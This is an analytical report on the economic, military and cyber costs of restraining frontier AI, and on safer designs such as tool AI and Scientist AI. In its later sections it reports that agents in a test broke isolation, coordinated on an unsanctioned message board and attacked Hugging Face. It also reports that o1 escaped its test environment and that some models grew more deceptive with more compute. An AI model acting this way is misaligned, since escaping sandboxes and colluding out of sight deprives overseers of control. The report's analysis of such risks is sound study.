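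Several of these disagreements concern events that nobody has observed, so more data on today's AI will not settle them soon. The evidence suggests that restraint would cost between almost nothing and several per cent of output over the next few years, with a smaller chance of a much larger loss. After 2030 the range of forecasts becomes so wide that the cost depends as much on how long restraint lasts as on which forecast is right.

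### A five-year delay and a permanent ban

RAND's growth rates illustrate the difference. Suppose an economy grows at 2 per cent a year without agents and at Agent World's rate once it has them. It could allow agents immediately, wait five years, or never allow them. The table shows how far output would fall short of its level without restraint.

| Agent World growth | Five-year delay: loss after 20 years | Five-year delay: loss after 40 years | Permanent ban: loss after 20 years | Permanent ban: loss after 40 years |
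|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 per cent (median) | 12 per cent | 12 per cent | 40 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5.8 per cent (mean) | 17 per cent | 17 per cent | 52 per cent | 77 per cent |

Once a delay ends, the economy stays a fixed percentage smaller than it would have been without one, whereas under a ban the gap widens every year. At the median rate, the five-year delay sets the economy back by only 2.8 years, because the economy still grows at 2 per cent during the delay.

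This example simplifies the timing. In most of Sytsma's runs, the two economies take 10 to 15 years to diverge clearly, so a delay would cost less at first than steady growth rates imply. Growth might also be unusually fast after a delay, because businesses would resume with better chips and more experience with AI. But the cost of a five-year delay stays low only if the delay ends on schedule, and an open-ended halt like MIRI's could cost nearly as much as a ban.

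### The risk worth taking for faster growth

These figures leave out the possibility that stronger AI systems kill people. A break-even probability is how likely such a catastrophe must be for its prevention to justify the cost of restraint.

Suppose first that a government cares only about total output until 2045. At RAND's median growth rates and 8 per cent discount rate, that output is worth 14.5 times current annual GDP with agents and 11.6 times without them. The government would break even if agents had a 20 per cent chance of immediately destroying the whole economy (1 − 11.6/14.5).

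But this calculation counts death only as lost output, and people value their lives more highly than that. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones, an economist who also worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, uses evidence that Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption. He imagines an AI that would raise growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone when people first used it.

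The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three-quarters if it is 2, and by seven-eighths if it is 3.

With γ at 2, a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 units in Jones's model, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The total value of the future is

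7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

where g is the growth rate and 0.02 combines a 1 per cent death rate with a 1 per cent discount for time. Growth of 2 per cent gives 325 units and growth of 10 per cent gives 341.7. The AI is therefore worth using only if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would give only 350 units and raise the limit to 7.1 per cent.

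| γ | Growth of 10 per cent | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 per cent | 93.4 per cent | 57.2 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29.0 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

Growth of 10 per cent is well above RAND's median of 4.6 per cent. If RAND's output growth stands in for growth in consumption per person, the median gives a break-even risk of only about 2.9 per cent when γ is 2. This is much lower than the 20 per cent risk that the same growth appeared to justify when the calculation counted only output and not lives.

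This conclusion could reverse if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, as Jones supposes in the last column of the table. Extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does, so people could reasonably accept a much higher risk. Giving more weight to the future strengthens both results. In Jones's example with infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the break-even risk to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for health, and raises it to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate.

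Jones made up his growth and mortality figures to illustrate the trade-off, not to estimate the actual risk. His main model treats the decision as now or never. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), adds the option of pausing while safety improves. Its corrected results from August 2025 favour a pause in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts longer life at the centre of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as

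(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. The enormous limit therefore comes from the assumed medicine, and says little about AI's effect on the economy.

Waiting can be better than launching at once if safety improves in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. If people launch at once, 80 per cent survive on average. If they wait a year, the risk falls to 18 per cent, but 2.5 per cent of the population dies during the wait, so average survival is again about 80 per cent (0.975 × 0.82). In Bostrom's model, the best delay in this case is eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting a year raises average survival from 50 to about 54 per cent, and the best delay is 9.4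 years. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5 per cent | Initial risk 20 per cent | Initial risk 50 per cent | Initial risk 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

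These are the best delays when people value every future year equally. Discounting later years by 3 per cent a year lengthens these delays in many cases. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, for example, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built a highly capable system but before they release it widely, because they could then run safety tests on the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause at that point lasts months or a few years. His argument counts against a halt that would keep developers from building such a system for decades.

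Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if medicine improved without it. Bostrom calculates that if people expected other research to reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. Better medicine would then partly substitute for the delayed AI.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, leaving out the future people whose lives human extinction would prevent. He acknowledges that including them could justify a much longer delay, and warns that his results are not a policy recommendation, since a badly designed pause could fail or do harm. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

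Jones and Bostrom reach different limits mainly because they make different assumptions about health. A government that expects stronger AI to make people richer, but not to help them live much longer, should accept only a small risk of extinction. A government that expects a cure for ageing and considers only its current citizens might accept a large risk. Neither author shows that such a cure is likely.

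### Who would bear the loss

Investors would bear the cost first, because they have already paid for data centres and chips expecting profits. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice that of a year earlier. About $108 billion of this, or about 93 per cent, came from data centres. DuPont, by comparison, depended very little on CFCs.

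Restraint would put only part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at risk, since customers also need chips to run existing models. How much would depend heavily on the terms. Plan A lets companies keep building data centres, although more slowly, and would probably leave Nvidia with a large market. The MIRI draft would end the race to train larger models, which would remove much of the reason to buy the newest chips.

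Lenders are also exposed. The largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it harder to predict who would lose money if AI earned less than expected. It also warned that share prices looked high on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI earning the profits that investors expected. A treaty that ruled out those profits could therefore cause losses well beyond the AI industry. Those losses could also occur without a treaty if stronger models arrived on schedule but earned too little.

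Adding a fall in share prices to the forecasts of lost output would count part of the same loss twice, because share prices already include the profits investors expect in later years. The fall still matters because it turns a distant and uncertain loss into an immediate one, with identifiable victims who can lobby against a treaty.

Over a longer period, owners of capital in general would lose more than workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output is almost a third higher than without AI, but total labour income hardly changes, so almost the entire gain goes to capital. The Forecasting Research Institute found that economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75 per cent of the country's wealth by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. With a halt, a state would also lose the chance to tax some of these gains and share them.

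In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. A halt could protect many of these workers, but it would cost others, such as builders and electricians, an average wage gain of about 34 per cent.

The people with the most to gain from stronger AI may have little influence over whether states restrain it. Jones calculates that poorer people should be willing to take more risk for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that old or seriously ill people also have reason to want superintelligence sooner, as they may not live through a long delay. These groups would benefit only if they got access to the medicines and income it produced, which neither faster growth nor a higher share price guarantees.

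## The military value states would forgo by restraining frontier AI

Studies of AI's military value contain few figures, whereas economists have competing growth forecasts. Most of the published work on military value consists of arguments, exercises with officials, and models whose authors chose the payoffs themselves. Cyber capability is the main exception, because researchers can test it.

Part of AI's military value is positional, meaning that it comes from having an advantage over a rival, so joint restraint cancels it. The rest is absolute, and a state would want it whatever its rival did. This includes cheaper logistics and defence against terrorists or states outside the agreement. In the two-state example, lost absolute value is part of the cost of restraint, c, and positional value is the transfer, p.

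Suppose an AI system would save each of two rival states 2 units a year on supplies, and would let a state that had it alone gain another 8 at its rival's expense. A general on either side could truthfully say that giving up the system alone would leave the state 10 worse off, because it would lose the savings and its rival would gain 8 at its expense. But if both states have the system, the gains of 8 cancel, so under a joint ban each would forgo only the 2 in savings.

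One system can have both kinds of value. Missile defences that protect a large power from a small nuclear state might also weaken deterrence between large powers. Positional value cancels out only among states that restrain themselves. If the United States and China both stopped and a third country did not, that country would gain ground on both.

CFCs had almost no military value of either kind. Armed forces used halons and CFC solvents, but they could rely on existing halon stocks and other ways of cleaning electronics. No government feared that a rival would gain a military advantage by having more CFCs. The positional losses were commercial, such as the market share that American producers lost to Europeans, so the ozone negotiators never had to consider a shift in the balance of power.

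### Arguments about a decisive lead

RAND has published much of the work on the consequences of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, which it describes as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of the profession.

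*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a simple game. The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B from adopting it later. The positional prize, the gain from being first rather than second, is A − B. If the countries are evenly matched, each can expect (A + B)/2 whether both hurry or neither does, so hurrying together adds danger without giving either an advantage. The paper concludes that countries will tend to race when they think the benefit of being first exceeds the added risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when they think it does not. A and B stand for whatever governments believe these benefits to be, and nobody has measured them.

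Beliefs about first-mover advantage seem to affect what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. They expect rivals to sabotage the leading project before this happens, through cyberattacks if possible and strikes on its data centres if necessary. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a lead is worth less than it appears, because a rival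 can take it away. They reason mainly by analogy with nuclear deterrence and do not measure what the lead is worth.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out a crisis. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires nearly the opposite, since the threat of sabotage deters a state only while its projects are easy to damage. Plan A also relies on vulnerability, by putting each side's new data centres within the other's reach.

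### Slow adoption and cheap drones

A lead in AI models gives a military advantage only when armed forces can use the models. According to a Lawfare analysis written before the models of 2026, AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs fundamentally in the near term. Past military revolutions required new weapons systems, new ways of fighting and reorganised forces as well as new technology. AI has advanced a great deal since that analysis, but a better model does not by itself retrain troops. If adoption takes five years, a rival whose models are several months behind has time to catch up before the lead matters on the battlefield.

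The number of weapons can also matter more than their quality. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI could change the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence. In one of its examples, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters that are each nine times as effective.

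The result comes from a mathematical model of attrition from the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, so a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so about 300 drones would survive. Real air combat is much messier, but the example shows why a country with slightly worse AI and many more factories might not be weaker.

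### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

The largest positional gain from AI would be the ability to avoid nuclear retaliation. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack, so the major powers hide missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers.

AI might help an attacker find those weapons by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. It might also break into the networks that carry launch orders, and help missile defences stop the few missiles that survived an attack. A state that could do all this could threaten its rival without fearing retaliation, so the positional value, p, would be very large.

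However, the attacker would need to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 43 per cent chance of destroying all eight (0.9⁸). Even at 99 per cent each, there is an 8 per cent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender can also use AI, and Heitzenrater and colleagues recommend that the US military use it for deception.

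This reply assumes that the submarines would fail independently, but one flaw in a communications network could cut off contact with the whole fleet at once. An attack on command systems may therefore be a greater danger than a search of the oceans. Governments have simple precautions against such an attack. British prime ministers, for example, leave sealed letters aboard missile submarines with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

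A reliable disarming strike therefore looks unlikely in the near future, but a government that feared one might build more warheads or keep them on higher alert even before one became possible. Joint restraint on AI would spare both sides that fear. None of the studies discussed here gives a probability that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence, so neither this benefit nor the value of a successful strike can be usefully quantified.

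### Claude Mythos Preview and the length of a cyber lead

Cyber weapons avoid much of the delay in adoption, because an attacker can use new software at once. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, and described the model as a leap in hacking ability.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and combined the results of about fifteen tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

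The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

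Tests of complete attacks also gave mixed results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, the model took over one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had managed even once. But Quinn reports that the institute could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which are the ones an armed force would care about most.

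These results suggest that being first would give a state an advantage for months rather than decades. On Epoch AI's trend, a developer exactly on schedule would match Mythos Preview in about seven months, and OpenAI would do so in about four. Defenders can also use that time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. A state could still do great harm by using a short lead during a war or crisis.

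The defensive gains are largely absolute, meaning one state can benefit without making its rivals less secure. When a company repairs a flaw in a widely used browser, it protects Chinese users as well as American ones. Under a joint halt, states would give up some of those repairs, but they would also prevent the development of models that are better at cyberattacks.

### Weaknesses in encryption

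In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic, neither result affected systems in use.

In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government about the weaknesses and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

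Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive government networks to move to those standards faster. NSA (2026) describes the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. British officials confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger to the public. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

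Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, so a state that relied on exclusive knowledge of them could not expect to keep it for long. Their statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs".

But a short lead in codebreaking can have lasting value. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Repairing a software flaw ends its usefulness to attackers, but new encryption cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already copied. The public does not know which algorithms are weak or how much computing an attack would need, so it cannot tell how much old traffic is at risk.

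Defenders have already reduced the value of any such lead by adopting post-quantum encryption, which about 70 per cent of British internet traffic uses, according to Whitehouse. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to it in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, as Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for even the highest-priority systems, and some equipment may need new hardware.

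Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. This is a good argument against restraint by one side, but a weaker one against a joint halt, which would also slow any adversary that kept to it. Still, the weaknesses already exist, and an intelligence agency's mathematicians might find them without frontier AI. A state would therefore lose some of the protection that early warning gives, even if every rival stopped too.

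### Gan's model of a joint pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), combines positional value, the danger of racing and the cost of inspection in one model. The model has a leading state and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

The follower needs longer than its six-month lag because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the time to catch up is

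T = lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. A value of 3.9 gives almost exactly 12 months. In Gan's full model, copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The six and twelve months both come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 81 per cent is what the model needs to reconcile them.

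The table shows what each state receives, before paying for inspection.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan's model is another prisoner's dilemma. It assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control, which the two states split equally, 2 each, if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a state's payoff and racing subtracts 0.8. Each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0, if both race.

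Each state's share of control is the same in both cases, so positional value does not affect the comparison. The gain of 1.5 comes from lower risk (0.9) and lower development costs (0.6). Inspection costs reduce this gain for both states.

Inspection becomes more expensive as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even while both states keep their models at the same level. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, so inspectors must work harder to detect the cheating in time.

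| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Inspection cost to each state | Payoff to each after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff drops below 1.0 and both states would rather race. If inspection costs half as much, they can keep cooperating through month 31.8, when too little time remains for cheating to succeed before the planned end of the 36-month pause. If inspection costs twice as much, they never start cooperating. The model has the same logic as the earlier discount-factor condition, in which slow detection made cheating more attractive.

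These dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the inputs. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also assumes that each state loses little by pausing, which leaves little room for lost growth or absolute military value. If each state lost 0.45 instead of 0.2, with everything else unchanged, then from the first day the burden of inspection would exceed the gain.

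The level of inspection in the table is also modest. At the start, a state that cheats has a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but cheating would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared a fatal surprise might insist on cutting the success rate to 10 per cent, which would cost each state about 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperating.

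Higher stakes do not necessarily make cooperation easier. Gan's underlying simulation implies an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and a 2.3 per cent chance after a full joint pause. With those figures, the states can cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so deadly that neither state could credibly threaten to restart it if the other cheated. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level first.

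### The American lead over China

Estimates of the American lead in AI are fairly similar. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses about seven months. Scher and colleagues estimated about six, the critique of Plan A suggested perhaps eight, and the AI Futures Project uses a range of four to eight. These estimates compare the countries' models, and the gap between their armed forces could be larger or smaller.

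Finke notes that each state's incentives when it signs an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the United States' lead over China. If the United States stops alone, it uses up its lead. If both stop where they are, the United States keeps its lead but gives up the chance to extend it, and China gives up the chance to overtake.

Suppose strategic control is worth 10 and the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race against China for it. The expected shares are 7 for the United States and 3 for China. An agreement that split control equally would give each country 5, so the United States would lose 2 and China would gain 2. If the reduced danger were worth 1 to each, the United States would be worse off by 1 overall and would refuse, while China would be better off by 3. A freeze that kept the shares at 7 and 3 would leave each better off by 1. Positional value therefore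 cancels completely only if the agreement leaves each side with the share it expected from the race.

Plan A's shared ceiling and published training methods would remove much of the American lead, so the United States would give up more than China. A freeze at present levels would preserve that lead, and China would give up more. The two governments may also disagree about who would win, and if both expect to, no terms can satisfy both.

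In Gan's model, a large lead both helps and hinders an agreement. It gives the leader time to respond to cheating. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the two could agree only if inspection became cheaper. But if the leader's advantage also entitles it to 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, and the last month in which cooperation is possible moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

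The leader can gain time by guarding its research. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from it would lengthen the 12 months to 14.9. Plan A would do the opposite, requiring companies to publish their methods so that cheating is easier to detect. Gan's model includes the financial cost of inspection but not the loss of secrets, which may matter more to a government that is ahead.

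## Safer AI designs as a substitute for unrestricted frontier AI

A state that gave up unrestricted frontier AI would lose less if a safer kind of AI could do most of the same work. Researchers have proposed four main kinds, each intended to remove the hazard by leaving out a feature of unrestricted AI. Narrow systems lack general knowledge, tool AI lacks autonomy, "Scientist AI" lacks goals, and bounded services don't perform open-ended tasks.

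### Four designs

The best-known narrow system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 it won an international contest with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement, and DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold cannot plan a cyberattack because it was not trained on information about computers or people.

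Using narrow AI systems instead of general ones removes the danger of losing control of a general system, but leaves much of the danger of misuse within each system's field. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues report that they set a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

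Tool AI can have broad knowledge. Its main advocates include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold has only high intelligence, and a self-driving car has autonomy but little generality. Aguirre would let developers build powerful systems that lack at least one of these traits, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that have all three. He would also cap training compute at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's cap, which leaves room for much stronger tools.

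*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI designed to have neither goals nor autonomy. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as the chance that a drug will cause liver damage. People would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

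A system that only predicts could still influence events, just as a published election forecast can change how people vote. To prevent this, the Scientist AI would answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. Its training objective would also have a single best solution, so more compute should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current AI systems, which in some experiments have become more deceptive when trained with more compute.

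The fourth design, described by the engineer Eric Drexler in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), is a collection of specialised services that he argued could provide everything people want from a general AI system. To develop a new chip, for example, a company might use one service to propose designs, another to simulate them and a third to look for faults, with engineers choosing among the results. Each service would have a fixed task, a budget and a deadline, so none would need lasting goals of its own.

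### The designs against the five tests

| Design | Service | Hazard | Cost | Timing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Excellent, but only on their own task | Misuse remains | Low where a good system exists | Ready in some fields | Often wide |
| Tool AI | Advice and research, but little unattended work | Returns if someone adds autonomy | Depends on the value of unattended work | Capable models exist, but lasting limits are unproven | Could be wide |
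| Scientist AI | Predictions, explanations and experiment designs | Removed if the theory is right | Unknown | The 2025 paper is a research plan | Unknown |
| Bounded services | Potentially most work | Depends on keeping services separate | Extra effort to coordinate and inspect | Many parts exist | Could be wide |

Narrow systems have the best record, but even together they do not yet cover the range of work that general models do. The Scientist AI has the most ambitious safety case but the least evidence. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it, but the 2025 paper proposes a design and does not test a finished system.

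Bounded services depend on being isolated from one another, and that isolation can fail. The evaluation organisation METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The incident does not refute Drexler's design, since those agents had much more freedom than his services would, but it shows that giving systems separate tasks does not guarantee they will stay separate.

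Tool AI has a different problem with the hazard test, because programmers can easily turn it into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the idea in 2011, compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool shows the answer to a person while the agent carries it out. Programmers can join these two steps as easily as they can separate them, though Karnofsky found the ease of separating them reassuring. A Scientist AI has the same problem, because a short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to succeed and then perform that action.

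The Scientist AI's three proposed uses are not all substitutes for AI agents. When it helps a medical researcher, it substitutes for an agent. When it acts as a guardrail, estimating the harm from another system's proposed actions and blocking the dangerous ones, it is mitigation, because the agent still exists. A guardrail would have to be extremely accurate. If it approved every action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and agents took ten million actions a day, up to ten harmful actions a day could pass. The third use is to help build superintelligent AI more safely, which a state that wanted to prevent superintelligence would regard as a new hazard.

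### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the independent researcher Gwern argues that users and developers will not be content with tools for long, because they have two reasons to turn tools into agents.

The first reason to build AI that acts instead of only advising is economic. People usually want a result, and advice is only a step towards it. A driver, for instance, would rather be taken to the destination than follow directions. People are also a bottleneck, as in the growth forecasts, so the gain from removing them grows as the software improves.

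Human supervision can also stop improving results. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and people chose among them. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a formal model to compare AI that can only advise people with autonomous AI, which can also do the work itself. Total output is higher with autonomous AI. But the least knowledgeable workers gain most from advice-only AI, because it helps them solve hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable gain most from autonomous AI, because they can hand it their routine work. In the model, a ban on autonomy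 would therefore reduce output, by an amount that depends on how capable the AI is, but share the remaining gains more evenly. Experts and the companies that employ them would have most reason to oppose it.

Gwern's second reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next or how long to think about a question will learn faster than one that must take whatever it is given. In statistics, experiments that adapt to early results can be at least 50 per cent more efficient than simple fixed ones. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it can match the tool when action is useless and do better when action helps.

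A tool can also become an agent through the advice it gives. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal. The plan should use the person's resources as effectively as possible, and the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

Developers may not be able to build docile AI systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training an AI system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. AI companies are also deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want that.

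### Replies to Gwern

One reply is that a country could ban agency and still keep most of the intelligence. On this view, a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text, which leaves it passive, and agency is a small addition that developers make later. But the two are harder to separate than they were in the early 2020s, because developers now also train models by letting them attempt long tasks and rewarding success.

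Another reply is that Gwern uses "agency" too broadly. A model's choice of which part of a document to read closely isn't dangerous. The dangerous kind of agency involves acting in the outside world over long periods without supervision, and many designs are possible between that and a system that only gives advice. Trading programs, for instance, act without waiting for approval, but only by buying and selling within set limits. This reply weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence more than the economic one, since the most valuable jobs are often long and open-ended.

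For some products, market pressure is also weaker than the essay implies. Nobody has replaced the ordinary spreadsheet with one that acts unprompted, because most people want a spreadsheet to wait for instructions. The proof that agents are at least as good as tools compares only their performance. A tool that performs slightly worse can be the better choice once the expected harm from accidents is included.

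The economic argument is mainly about unilateral restraint. A company that keeps people in control loses customers to companies that don't, and an army that keeps people in control may lose battles. This disadvantage is the positional loss, p, in the two-state example. If every competitor had to use tools, p would disappear and only the lost output would remain. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reason to expect voluntary tool AI to fail, but much weaker reason to expect a well-enforced joint ban on agents to fail.

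### How much a tool can add to research

How much output is lost depends on what tools can do. In RAND's Tool World, described earlier, a tool raises a researcher's output by 10 to 90 per cent. Sytsma classes this range as "weakly grounded". An appendix gives it as 10 to 80 per cent and bases it on estimates of 14 to 60 per cent for various occupations. The appendix cites a 2018 OpenAI post, *AI and Compute*, for those estimates, but the post is about the computing power used for training, so the citation is probably a mistake.

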